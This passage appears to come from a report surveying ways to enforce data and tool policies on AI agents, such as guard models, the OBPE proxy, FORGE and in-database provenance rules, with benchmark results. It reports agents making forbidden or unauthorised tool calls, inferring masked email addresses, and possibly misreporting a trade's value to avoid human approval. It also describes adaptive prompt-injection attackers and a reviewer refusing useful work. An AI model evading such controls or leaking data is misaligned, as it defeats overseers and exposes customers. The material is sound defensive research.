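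A faithful translation of a policy also copies its omissions. Zheng and colleagues examined four AI companies' privacy policies, and none explicitly protected social security numbers. Agents running on Claude and Gemini passed a social security number to a web search tool whose description presented it as a way to save files. AudAgent blocked this only because its developers had added a rule of their own.

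Translation can also work for rules about the order of events. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the written instructions for agents' tools into logical constraints. A solver, a program that tests whether constraints can all hold at once, then checks them against the agent's whole history. For example, if a rule requires one tool to validate a file before another uses it, the solver can detect a missing validation even though each call looks normal. On 152 labelled runs, the system caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

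How much of a policy can be enforced by code depends on the job. Hong and colleagues examined three benchmarks for agents with narrow tasks and found that code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, such as validating the arguments of a call. For the remaining quarter or so, a company would need a model's judgement, a person's judgement or a clearer rule.

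### A data-access controller tested on fourteen cases

Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, combine a language model with fixed rules. Their controller decides whether an employee may have access to a dataset. It uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which receives the request, the policies and metadata but never the data itself. The controller works through six stages:

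1. **Context:** extract the purpose, the retention period and any plans to share the data.
2. **User:** check the requester's identity, role and clearance, and whether the request conflicts with the requester's other duties.
3. **Data:** determine how sensitive the dataset is, including when someone combines it with other data.
4. **Purpose:** decide whether the requester has a legitimate business need.
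5. **Compliance:** find the laws and internal policies that apply.
6. **Risk and decision:** approve, deny or approve on conditions, with reasons.

In the paper's worked example, an analyst wants a table of transactions to predict which customers will leave. The policy forbids using raw personal data for modelling, so the controller approves the request on condition that someone replaces the identifiers with tokens. The data-protection officer must also agree before the data leaves the region.

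Before the final stage, the controller applies ten hard gates, any of which can automatically deny the request. They cover cases such as requests with no stated purpose, requests for restricted financial data without clearance, and sharing outside the company without an agreement. The result still depends on the model, because the gates use findings from the first five stages. If the model accepts a vague phrase as a purpose, the gate for missing purposes won't stop the request.

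The researchers wrote fourteen test cases across seven kinds of request, including emergencies, financial data and sharing with outsiders. The model alone made the right decision in ten. With the gates, the controller made the right decision in thirteen:

| Correct decision | Cases | Model alone | With hard gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 4 | 4 approved | 4 approved |
| Deny | 5 | 2 denied, 3 approved on conditions | 5 denied |
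| Approve on conditions | 5 | 4 approved on conditions, 1 approved outright | 4 approved on conditions, 1 approved outright |

The paper reports that false approvals on must-deny cases fell from three in five to none. However, its definition of a false approval counts only outright approvals, and there were initially none of those. The model had wrongly approved three requests with conditions, which is still serious, since one involved sharing data with a third party without an agreement. The gates corrected all three, but not the controller's remaining error, which was to approve a request for historical sales data outright when it should have imposed conditions.

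Fourteen cases are too few to show how reliable the controller is. The researchers report a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of 69% to 99% with the gates, and 45% to 88% for the model alone. The controller was right on all five must-deny requests, but the interval there is 57% to 100%, so the results are compatible with a controller that fails to deny two in five such requests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a company would need to test about 300 must-deny requests without an error.

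The gates corrected three errors, which were a missing purpose, a missing clearance and a missing agreement, and each of these has its own gate. More cases of the same kind would not show how the gates handle violations that their designers didn't anticipate, and the researchers had no separate set of cases to test this. They ran the cases five times and got the same decision each time in thirteen of the fourteen, which shows how consistent the decisions are but not what other violations the gates would catch.

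The other measures add little. Experts judged all fourteen decisions appropriate both with and without the gates, so they rated denying a forbidden request the same as conditionally approving it. They rated the written reasons between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. The paper concludes that the controller outperforms its baselines, but reports no results for manual review or rule-based systems, which it set out to include in the comparison.

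### How often current models miss violations

Shang and colleagues provide a much larger test, with 254 simulated software environments that include databases and tools. It covers ten kinds of rule, such as spending limits, access only to one's own records and approval by two people. Every violation uses a permitted tool, so a guard can't succeed by blocking forbidden tools. Half of the 1,374 test episodes contain a violation.

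An attacking model wrote the requests, and a working agent that had not seen the policy proposed the tool calls. Each guard judged the same calls. The table shows the share of violating episodes in which a forbidden call ran, and the share of harmless episodes that the guard blocked. The familiar environments come from groups that also supplied training data for the last guard in the table, and the new environments come from other groups.

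| Guard | Violations missed, familiar | Harmless blocked, familiar | Violations missed, new | Harmless blocked, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| Clef-Flash | 13.5% | 12.1% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on the researchers' examples | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

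The best guard missed about one violation in twelve. If one episode in 1,000 broke the policy, the guard would also block about 75 harmless episodes for every violation that occurred.

A guard may flag a violation and still fail to stop it. Before training, Qwen3-14B flagged 97% of the forbidden calls in familiar environments, but forbidden calls still ran in 20% of violating episodes. It often returned "verify" instead of "block", and only "block" stopped a call in the main test. A company using such a guard would need to make "verify" hold the call until someone had checked it.

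Giving the policy to the working agent instead of a separate guard also helped. In familiar environments, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden calls in 98.5% of violating episodes without the policy and 14.8% with it. Several of the guards had similar results, but the comparison isn't exact because the agent could change its plan, whereas the guards judged fixed calls.

The trained guard has an advantage in this test because its training examples came from the same rule templates as the test cases, even those in the "new" environments. On another benchmark's records of longer runs by teams of agents, it missed 19% of violating runs and raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 harmless ones. Those runs averaged about 15 calls each, which left many chances for a false alarm.

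The test also covers only violations that a guard can detect from a single call. To label the cases reliably, the researchers kept only those that a program could decide, so a complete set of coded checks would in principle have caught every violation. They did not compare the guards with such checks. They trained a guard because companies often have rules that nobody has turned into code.

Results on other benchmarks vary widely. Jiang and colleagues measured F1, which combines recall and precision, for detecting agents' unsafe behaviour on six benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 84% and GPT-5.4 averaged 83%, but on one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, they scored 52% and 56%. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to detect harmful content, averaged 42%. A guard of this kind may be unable to tell who is allowed to open a customer's record.

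### Unclear rules, cost and persuasion

The main argument for guard agents is that they can apply rules nobody has managed to code. For a common kind of rule, such as "Share customer data only for a legitimate business need", a model can compare the analyst's stated purpose with the columns requested. Kumar and colleagues add that compliance staff can write and change such policies without a programmer.

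The same vagueness makes the model's decisions hard to check. If two managers would disagree about whether a sales campaign is a legitimate need, there is no correct answer to compare the model's decision with. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that checks records of agents' actions for policy violations. It caught 63.6% of violations, and ambiguous policy wording accounted for 7 of its 22 false alarms. The other 15 came from information the agents had not recorded in a structured form.

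Different models can also judge the same behaviour differently. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used models from three providers to score the same records for compliance with written policies. The choice of judge changed one system's score by as much as 0.22, although the ranking of the systems stayed the same. If a company replaces its guard's model, the guard could therefore start denying requests it used to allow, even though the policy has not changed. The company can detect this before the switch by running the new model on past requests with agreed answers.

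The total delay a guard adds depends on how often it runs. The paper on the fourteen-case controller reports only that its median response time was under a minute. That is fast for a request that would otherwise wait for a manager, but even half a minute would be too long to add to every tool call in the ticket pipeline. AudAgent's translated checks added between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds to a whole task. Kumar and colleagues suggest storing the answers to checks that depend only on fixed facts, such as a user's role, so the model doesn't have to repeat those checks.

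A guard agent also has to read text written by the people it is supposed to control. The analyst who wants the phone numbers writes the request, and a customer may have written the ticket that led to a tool call. Either text could contain a false claim or an instruction aimed at the guard. Shang and colleagues trained their guard against an attacking model that kept adding new ways of phrasing requests. Missed violations in familiar environments fell to 8.2%, from 10.8% when the guard was trained against an attacker with a fixed set of methods. But the final test used fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how the guard would perform against someone who learns from each refusal.

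A company can reduce this exposure by taking as many facts as possible from its own systems. The guard can get the analyst's role from the staff directory and the table's sensitivity from the data catalogue, rather than from the request. The purpose is harder to verify, because usually the only evidence is what the analyst wrote.

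## Fixed rules between agents and their tools

Anyone whose text reaches a guard agent can try to persuade it. Fixed-rule enforcement removes that opportunity by leaving the decision to ordinary code, which returns the same result whenever the call, the policy and the system state are the same. No wording in a ticket can make the code ignore a $500 limit. But code can't apply a vague rule, such as one that requires a legitimate business need.

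A company can run this code at the tool boundary, where an agent's calls pass to an outside system and responses return. Redpanda's *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026), a product announcement from a data-infrastructure company, describes a problem that such rules can solve. An agent that sorts support tickets needs access to one board in Jira, a program for tracking tasks and faults, but it runs on an employee's credential, which gives it access to all fifty. A customer has pasted an API key, which works like a password for software, into a ticket. The agent reads the ticket and repeats the key when someone asks it an innocent question.

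Redpanda's solution is Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), published in August 2026. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, proves some of its properties and tests a simplified version. "Out of band" means that the policy reaches the enforcement code through channels the agent can't read or change. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a limit of ten trades an hour. A counter in the company's gateway enforces it, so the agent can't ignore the limit as it might ignore an instruction in its prompt.

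### One call through the boundary

Suppose the summary agent in the ticket pipeline asks the ticket database for up to 500 open complaints. The call goes to a proxy, a program between the agent and the database. The platform that runs the agents attaches the agent's identity to the call, separately from the arguments the model writes. The proxy uses this identity to select the policy, so an agent can't gain broader access by claiming to be another agent.

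Akidau and colleagues demonstrated the same idea with agents that manage investments for several clients. When an agent looks up a client's holdings, the gateway identifies the client from the agent's credential and adds the client number to the call. The model can't get the number wrong because it doesn't supply it.

Next, a connector translates the call into typed fields for the agent, the action, the type of record, the arguments, and the fields that may come back. The rules can then refer to an action such as "list" and a record type such as "ticket" instead of the name of a tool. Someone has to write a connector for each outside system, and the rules can't cover an action or field that the connector leaves out.

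The gate then makes one of three decisions:

- **Permit:** the call continues to the next step.
- **Defer:** the proxy stores the call and sends nothing to the database until an authorised person approves it. For example, a policy might require the on-call manager to approve changes to top-priority tickets. If nobody decides before the deadline, the answer is no.
- **Deny:** the call stops, and the agent receives an error that doesn't identify the rule.

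If the gate permits the call, the proxy narrows the query before sending it. It might add a condition that tickets must belong to the billing team, and lower the limit from 500 records to 100. The database then returns only tickets that meet both the agent's conditions and the proxy's.

When the response comes back, the proxy first removes any records that the agent isn't allowed to see. It does this before removing fields because a rule about records may depend on a field that the agent can't read, such as the team name. It then removes forbidden fields, masks values such as email addresses, searches the remaining text for patterns such as passwords, and passes what is left to the agent. The pattern search is only a best effort, like the personal-data filters described earlier.

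Updates need a different kind of narrowing. If the database agent may change a ticket's summary but not the customer's address, the proxy can remove the address from the update. This is safe only if the database leaves a missing field unchanged. If it treats a missing field as blank, the proxy has to deny the whole update.

### The owner's policy sets the maximum

The team responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which applies to every agent. A separate agent policy can add restrictions for one agent. Only the owner policy can make a call eligible to proceed. If allowed(X) is everything that policy X lets through, the two-tier rule is:

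allowed(owner and agent policies together) ⊆ allowed(owner policy alone)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The agent policy can make the left side smaller, but it can't add anything that the owner has withheld. The proxy combines the two policies as follows:

- decision = the stricter of the two, with deny stricter than defer, and defer stricter than permit
- records = those that meet the agent's request and both policies' conditions
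- record limit = the lowest limit that applies
- fields = those that both policies allow

Suppose the owner policy lets agents list up to 500 tickets and see the ticket number, text and customer name. The summary agent's policy limits it to 100 tickets from the billing team and allows the ticket number, text and payment history. The agent receives at most 100 billing tickets, with only their numbers and text. It can't see customer names because its own policy omits them, or payment history because the owner policy does.

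Millstone and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result and adding a restriction can't widen access. The proof doesn't cover new permissions from the owner, which can widen access, or the search for patterns in free text. Because it covers only the design, the researchers separately tested whether the code matches that design.

The proof also can't show that the owner chose the right maximum. If the owner releases payment history by mistake, any agent without a stricter policy of its own can read it. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, the documentation for its commercial product, warns that a saved change doesn't take effect everywhere at once. An agent could therefore keep its access briefly after the owner withdraws it.

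### What the guarantee depends on

The most important condition is complete mediation, meaning that every relevant call and response passes through the guardrail. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made checking every access to every object a design principle for computer security. If the summary agent has the database password, it can bypass the proxy and all its rules, so OBPE keeps the password behind the proxy. Hiding a tool from the agent's tool list isn't enough, because the agent may still be able to call it.

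Other fixed-rule systems have the same condition. Chen and colleagues, for example, limit OpenAgentFlow's guarantee to actions that pass through the points where a company has installed its checks.

The rules also depend on trustworthy data. In the investment demonstration, the gateway sends trades above a threshold to a person for approval. The agent can't see or change the threshold, but the gateway relies on the agent's own estimate of the trade's value. The agent could therefore avoid approval by misreporting that value, although Akidau and colleagues argue that it can't. A safer rule would calculate the value from the number of shares and the market price.

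The proxy needs information about which fields a response contains before it can remove one. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool declare the format of its inputs and outputs. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular open-source MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. All of the tools declared an input format, but only 234 (13%) declared an output format.

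For the other 87%, a proxy could check the arguments of a call but would have no declared format to check the response against. A company can change the tool to declare one, or write its own description of the format and update it whenever the tool changes. The survey didn't cover companies' private tools or servers that generate their tool definitions while running, so the share could be different for those. Millstone and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by writing the connectors themselves.

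### Results on 71 tasks

The researchers tested OBPE on 71 tasks that used simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran each task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

The researchers measured safety mainly by counting trace failures, which they identified from records of each trial instead of asking a model to judge. A trial had a trace failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had fulfilled the request. The researchers counted a trial as safe and useful if the agent completed permitted work through the expected tools, without a trace failure or any other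 disclosure of a protected fact.

The main comparison was between agents whose prompt contained six rules for handling data and agents that had the same prompt plus OBPE:

| Outcome, all four models | No data rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
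| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt made the agents much less likely to repeat protected values, but they still read protected data in about half the trials. A company that checked only the final answers would greatly overestimate how well the prompt worked.

Some of the fall in fulfilled requests was intended, because the policy required the proxy to deny ten of the tasks and defer two. Agents with OBPE fulfilled none of these twelve tasks, which could account for at most 17 points of the 18-percentage-point fall. They fulfilled 72% of the 54 tasks for which the proxy had to narrow or mask something, and 90% of the five that it should have passed unchanged.

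The policy had to act on 66 of the 71 tasks, and the other five are too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct harmless work. In an ordinary pipeline, most calls might comply with the policy. The rise in safe and useful work from 22.0% to 58.9% also depends on the test's mix of tasks, because OBPE would have had much less to improve if the prompted agents had rarely broken the policy.

The raw percentages also give more weight to scenarios with more tasks. The 71 tasks belong to 35 groups of related scenarios, of which the largest has 12 tasks and 23 have only one. The researchers therefore compared the same tasks with and without OBPE and gave each group equal weight. By this measure, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and increased safe and useful work by 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

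These paired estimates are better evidence than the raw differences of 57 and 37 points, and they still show a large effect. Trace failures fell by between 32 and 49 points for each of the four models. When GPT-5 judged the same trials as a check on Claude, the gain in safe and useful work was 19.1 points. No humans checked Claude's or GPT-5's judgements.

A fault in the simulated systems affected 116 trials in the main comparison. After the proxy combined the agent's conditions with the policy's, the simulated database sometimes applied a broader filter than it should have or lost the order of the results. When the researchers excluded these trials, trace failures still fell by 40.5 points, so the fault doesn't explain the result. The fault also shows how a connected system can weaken a rule that the proxy has applied correctly.

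The tests don't show how OBPE would perform with real Jira or ServiceNow data, which may include formatted text and nested records that the simulations left out. The prototype could hold a call but not resume it after approval, so the tests didn't cover the full approval process. The researchers work for Redpanda, which sells OBPE, and they wrote both the policies and the tests. They released the code and records, so others can check the analysis, but an independent test on a company's own traffic would be stronger evidence.

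### Which rules made the difference

Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers added OBPE's protections one at a time. Record controls, the first step, can deny a call, narrow its query or filter the returned records:

| Protection | No trace failure | Request fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record controls | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
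| Also masking fields and restricting updates | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masking patterns in free text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With only the six rules in its prompt, the same model avoided a trace failure in about 38% of trials. Record controls raised this to 47%, because they can't hide a protected field in a record that the agent is allowed to read. A company that checks only whether an agent may open a record would therefore not prevent most of these failures.

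The paired estimates for the later steps are again smaller than the raw differences. Removing fields avoided another 9.9 points of failures, masking and update restrictions together avoided 7.8, and the search for patterns avoided 11.5. The final 100% applies only to the credentials in these test records, and a credential in an unfamiliar format could still get through.

The researchers also compared OBPE with a reviewer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each message from the agent and either passed or replaced it. With this reviewer, 58.6% of Sonnet's trials had a trace failure, and 19.7% were safe and useful. The reviewer needed 930 extra model calls, while OBPE needed none.

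The reviewer could hardly have done well on this measure, which also counts what the agent read and changed before it wrote the message. The comparison is too harsh on the reviewer for a company that cares only about what its agents disclose in their answers. But agents with the reviewer also fulfilled fewer requests (58.7%, compared with 66.2% for agents with OBPE), partly because the reviewer sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal.

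In 20 of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker that could change its approach after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9%) against agents with only the prompt rules, and in 2 of 227 (0.9%) against agents that also had OBPE. A software fault left another 22 runs incomplete. The attacker didn't know how OBPE worked and didn't look for faults in the connectors, so an attacker who studied the system might do better.

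### What still leaked

In four of the 1,065 trials with all of OBPE's protections, the agent's final answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agent had worked out the address from a person's name and the usual format of addresses at that domain, such as a first name, a dot and a surname. In some of those four trials, the agent revealed the address while explaining why it would not disclose it.

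OBPE had removed the address from the response, as intended. To prevent this inference, the owner would also have to hide the name or the address format, but many tasks need the name.

In another trial, an agent learned parts of hidden email addresses by counting the records that matched its searches. The proxy masked the addresses in the results, but the database still used the real ones to evaluate the agent's search conditions. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one match for each.

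The main safety measure didn't count this as a failure because no exact protected value appeared. The two judges disagreed about how serious it was. Claude marked the answer as disclosing a protected fact, while GPT-5 marked it as revealing only the existence or type of protected data.

A proxy could refuse an agent's search conditions on hidden fields. It would still have to allow such conditions in the owner's rules, which may use a hidden field to decide which records an agent can see. Other possible defences include rounding counts, refusing to report on very small groups and limiting the number of related searches. Millstone and colleagues didn't test any of them.

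### Rules that depend on earlier events

The version of OBPE in these tests doesn't use earlier actions to decide whether to permit a call, so it could miss a leak that takes several ordinary-looking steps, like the earlier payroll example. FORGE, first released in February 2026, can enforce rules about what happened before a call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

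FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool outputs in a graph, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an agent acts, it follows these links backwards and checks the action against rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for database queries. A rule might block any email to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted text and secret data. If one rule permits an action and another denies it, FORGE blocks it.

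The researchers tested this on MALADE, a team of five agents that studies whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One agent chooses representative drugs, and another reviews the choice. For each drug, a third agent asks about the outcome, and a fourth, called FDAHandler, looks up the label in a database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A fifth agent combines the findings. The access rule, in plain notation, is:

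allow a request to the FDA database if:
- FDAHandler sent the request, and
- the user it is working for has permission to use FDA data, and
- FDAHandler has received approval during its current session

A new session starts each time the third agent asks FDAHandler for information, so approval for one request doesn't carry over to the next.

Palumbo and colleagues gave the team three questions, including whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. They ran each question five times with FORGE and five times without it. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests without FORGE, including at least one in every trial. They also attempted 40 with FORGE, which blocked them all. The team answered correctly in all thirty trials. FORGE increased the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, because agents had to get approval and try again.

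Approval was easy to get. After blocking a request, FORGE told the agent to keep calling the approval tool until a call succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that FORGE can make agents complete a required step before they act, and that these agents could recover from being blocked. It doesn't show how they would respond if a supervisor refused a request.

A larger test on AgentDojo, the simulated office, banking and travel tasks used in the detector tests, shows what stricter rules can cost. The agents ran on GPT-4o, with a standard defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool outputs:

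| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Check where an action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Block consequential actions after the agent reads untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strictest rules stopped slightly more attacks but nearly halved the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. Many tasks require an agent to read outside text before it acts. In the ticket pipeline, customers write every ticket, so those rules might stop the database agent from saving any summary. Rules about the origin of each detail could still permit the update if the customer number came from the company's own records.

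Enforcement that stops every attack can also block harmless requests. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test in which enforcement outside the agent reduced successful attacks from 18.5% to 0.0%, but also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool.

Fixed rules can also help an agent finish its work. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can correct the mistake. Of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE blocked something, 52 still succeeded. The median check took less than a millisecond.

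FORGE's guarantee requires complete mediation and an accurate record of events. If the graph lacks a link between a secret file and an email, the rules may permit a leak. Extra links cause false alarms. FORGE treats each message from a model as dependent on the entire conversation history that the model received, so one untrusted document can restrict an agent for as long as the document stays in that history.

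### Turning a written policy into fixed rules

Translating a written policy into code can leave rules out, as described earlier, or produce a faulty rule that stops the whole pipeline. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the written policies in τ²-bench. One policy required agents to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past this step.

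NOMOS checks each proposed rule against the tool descriptions without using a language model. It looks for rules that block their own preconditions, refer to arguments that a tool doesn't have, or can never apply. These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules.

A rule can pass these checks and still block ordinary work. Yu and colleagues therefore replayed recorded conversations to see which successful calls the rules would have refused. During development, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in conversations where the agent had completed its task correctly. A company with records of its agents' past conversations could run the same test before switching on a new policy.

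The finished rules reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The airline starting figure falls to 36.8% if the policy is read as allowing one customer confirmation to cover several changes. With the rules in place, the agents also made fewer data-changing calls on the airline tasks, 116 instead of 353, but they became more likely to succeed on every attempt when they repeated a task two to four times.

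The researchers also compared NOMOS with Progent, a system in which a language model writes new rules for each request. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, both systems used the same model for the agent:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 harmless tasks, so the difference between 62.5% and 70.8% could be due to chance. The difference in attacks is easier to explain. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill "like last month", the request doesn't contain an account number, so Progent can't use it to restrict the recipient. NOMOS has a permanent rule that the agent may pay only accounts that the user named or has paid before.

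That rule also has gaps. In 8 of 288 attack trials, the agent redirected a planted payment to an account the user had paid before, which the policy allows. When a user asked the agent to pay a new bill from a file, NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the file, and the rule could not distinguish a genuine number from one planted by an attacker.

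## Rules enforced inside the database

A proxy at the tool boundary can remove rows and fields from a database's response, but it can't identify which records went into a total. Suppose the ticket pipeline's digest gives the average refund for each region. If only one customer in a region received a refund, the average reveals that customer's refund. The summary agent had permission to read the record, and the digest contains no name or account number, so access rules and personal-data filters would both let the digest through.

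Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, describes a way to build such rules into the database query itself. The main example is an agent that prepares tax returns. It reads a table of receipts, decides how much of each one is a business expense, and writes the results into a table of expenses. It has to follow three rules:

- **Private:** the agent may release only totals that cover several users, never one user's receipts.
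- **Grounded:** every expense must come from a real receipt.
- **Law-abiding:** US tax law allows a deduction of at most 50% for a meal.

Ordinary controls can't enforce the meal rule. The agent has to read every receipt, so an access rule can't hide the meals. A database can check each new expense against a fixed condition, but that check can't read the receipts table, where the word "meal" appears. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that developed the method, adds that a filter on tool calls runs too early to determine which records will contribute to a result. A filter on the output runs late enough but receives only the finished values.

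Many laws restrict how people combine data they are allowed to read. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a US law that requires schools to report test results separately by characteristics such as ethnicity and disability. An analyst with access to every student's record could break that law with a correct query for the overall average.

### Which rows produced the answer

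Provenance is the record of which input rows produced each output row. Suppose two users have five receipts between them:

| Receipt | User | Category | Cost | Share the agent wants to deduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Ana | Office | $40 | 100% |
| r2 | Ben | Office | $60 | 100% |
| r3 | Ana | Meal | $120 | 100% |
| r4 | Ben | Meal | $50 | 50% |
| r5 | Ben | Travel | $90 | 80% |

If the agent turns each receipt into an expense, the provenance of each expense is one receipt. If it asks for the total spent on meals, the answer is $170 and its provenance is r3 and r4.

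When a query combines tables, provenance also records which rows the database paired. If u is Ben's user record, a query that pairs it with two of his receipts, r2 and r4, and adds up their costs has the provenance u·r2 + u·r4. The database might add up the receipts first and then look up the user, which gives u·(r2 + r4). The answer is the same, but the first expression has four entries and the second has three. A rule that counted entries could therefore permit or block the same query depending on how the database ran it. To avoid this, Summers evaluates every rule on the expanded list of pairs.

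### From policy to rewritten query

With slightly simplified column names, the policy for meals looks like this:

```
SOURCE Receipts
SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.category != 'Meal'
        OR Expenses.share <= 0.5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The policy applies whenever a query reads from the source (receipts) and writes to the sink (expenses). The constraint must hold for each new expense and the receipt it came from. The last line sets the action on failure. REMOVE drops the offending row, and KILL cancels the whole query. A company can also supply its own function, for example to correct the row.

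The database rejects r3 in the table above because it is a meal and the agent tried to deduct all of it. It inserts the other four expenses, including r4, a meal deducted at exactly 50%. The tax return stays lawful, but Ana loses a $60 deduction for the dinner unless the agent tries again with a lower share.

The grounding rule marks the receipts table as a required source. Any query that writes an expense without reading a receipt fails, so the agent can't record a car purchase that never happened.

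A layer called Passant enforces the policies by rewriting each query before the database runs it. For the meal rule, it adds a condition to the insertion. The privacy rule also needs a calculation. Suppose the agent asks for the total in each category:

```
SELECT category, SUM(cost)
FROM Receipts
GROUP BY category
```

In simplified form, Passant adds one line:

```
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT user) > 1
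```

The database now counts the users behind each total while it adds up the costs, and keeps only totals that cover more than one user:

| Category | Total | Provenance | Users | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | $100 | r1, r2 | 2 | Yes |
| Meal | $170 | r3, r4 | 2 | Yes |
| Travel | $90 | r5 | 1 | No |

A minimum of two users is weak protection. Ana spent $40 on office supplies and can subtract that from the $100 total to find out what Ben spent. A minimum of three would prevent this unless two of the users shared their amounts.

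### Speed

Databases could already record provenance, but recording all of it can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Passant computes only what the policy needs, such as the number of users. Summers tested it on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, using five database engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. With one policy in force, the rewritten queries were on average no slower than the originals.

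In a larger test on DuckDB, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query but one, which checks whether a matching row exists. A database can normally stop at the first match, but Passant makes it find them all because each match is part of the provenance. An older method, which records provenance first, made some of the other queries 20 to 750 times slower.

Having many policies need not slow Passant down either. If a million users each choose a minimum group size, Passant enforces only the largest, since a total from a group that large also meets the other minimums. Policies that don't follow a common template may not reduce to a single check like this. The speed tests also used simple constraints, such as a minimum quantity. A policy that calls a language model for each row would be much slower.

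### Language models checking the same kind of rule

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which language models checked 13 TPC-H queries against 1 to 32 simple policies, such as a limit of 30 on the average quantity. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 score of only 0.4 and took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. A guard that flagged everything would get the same F1 score if a quarter of the checks were violations.

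The models had little chance of doing better because they received only the query and the first 100 rows of its result, while the policy concerned the input rows. If a query returned monthly sales without quantities, for example, no reader could work out the average. The low score is good evidence against giving a guard agent only a query and its output, but weaker evidence of how well the models would apply the rule with the right data.

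DAPLab ran a similar test with the meal rule. It had GPT 5.5 and a Claude Opus model, at several levels of reasoning effort, judge ten queries per setting, five of which broke the rule. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT 5.5 achieved by rejecting every query. Ten queries are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, but a guard that rejects every query would stop the pipeline.

A third test gave a very different result. Summers created 1,000 items that move between states, as a support ticket moves from open to under review to closed. An item in state A could move only to B, an item in B could move back to A or on to C, and an item in C could not move. Of 1,000 updates, 30% broke these rules. GPT-5.2 received the rules and each update. Neither it nor Passant made any errors, but Passant was about a hundred times faster.

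The result suggests that a model can apply a clear rule reliably when its prompt contains the facts. For rules like this one, the main reasons to enforce them in the database are speed, cost and the guarantee of the same decision every time.

### What a rule on one query misses

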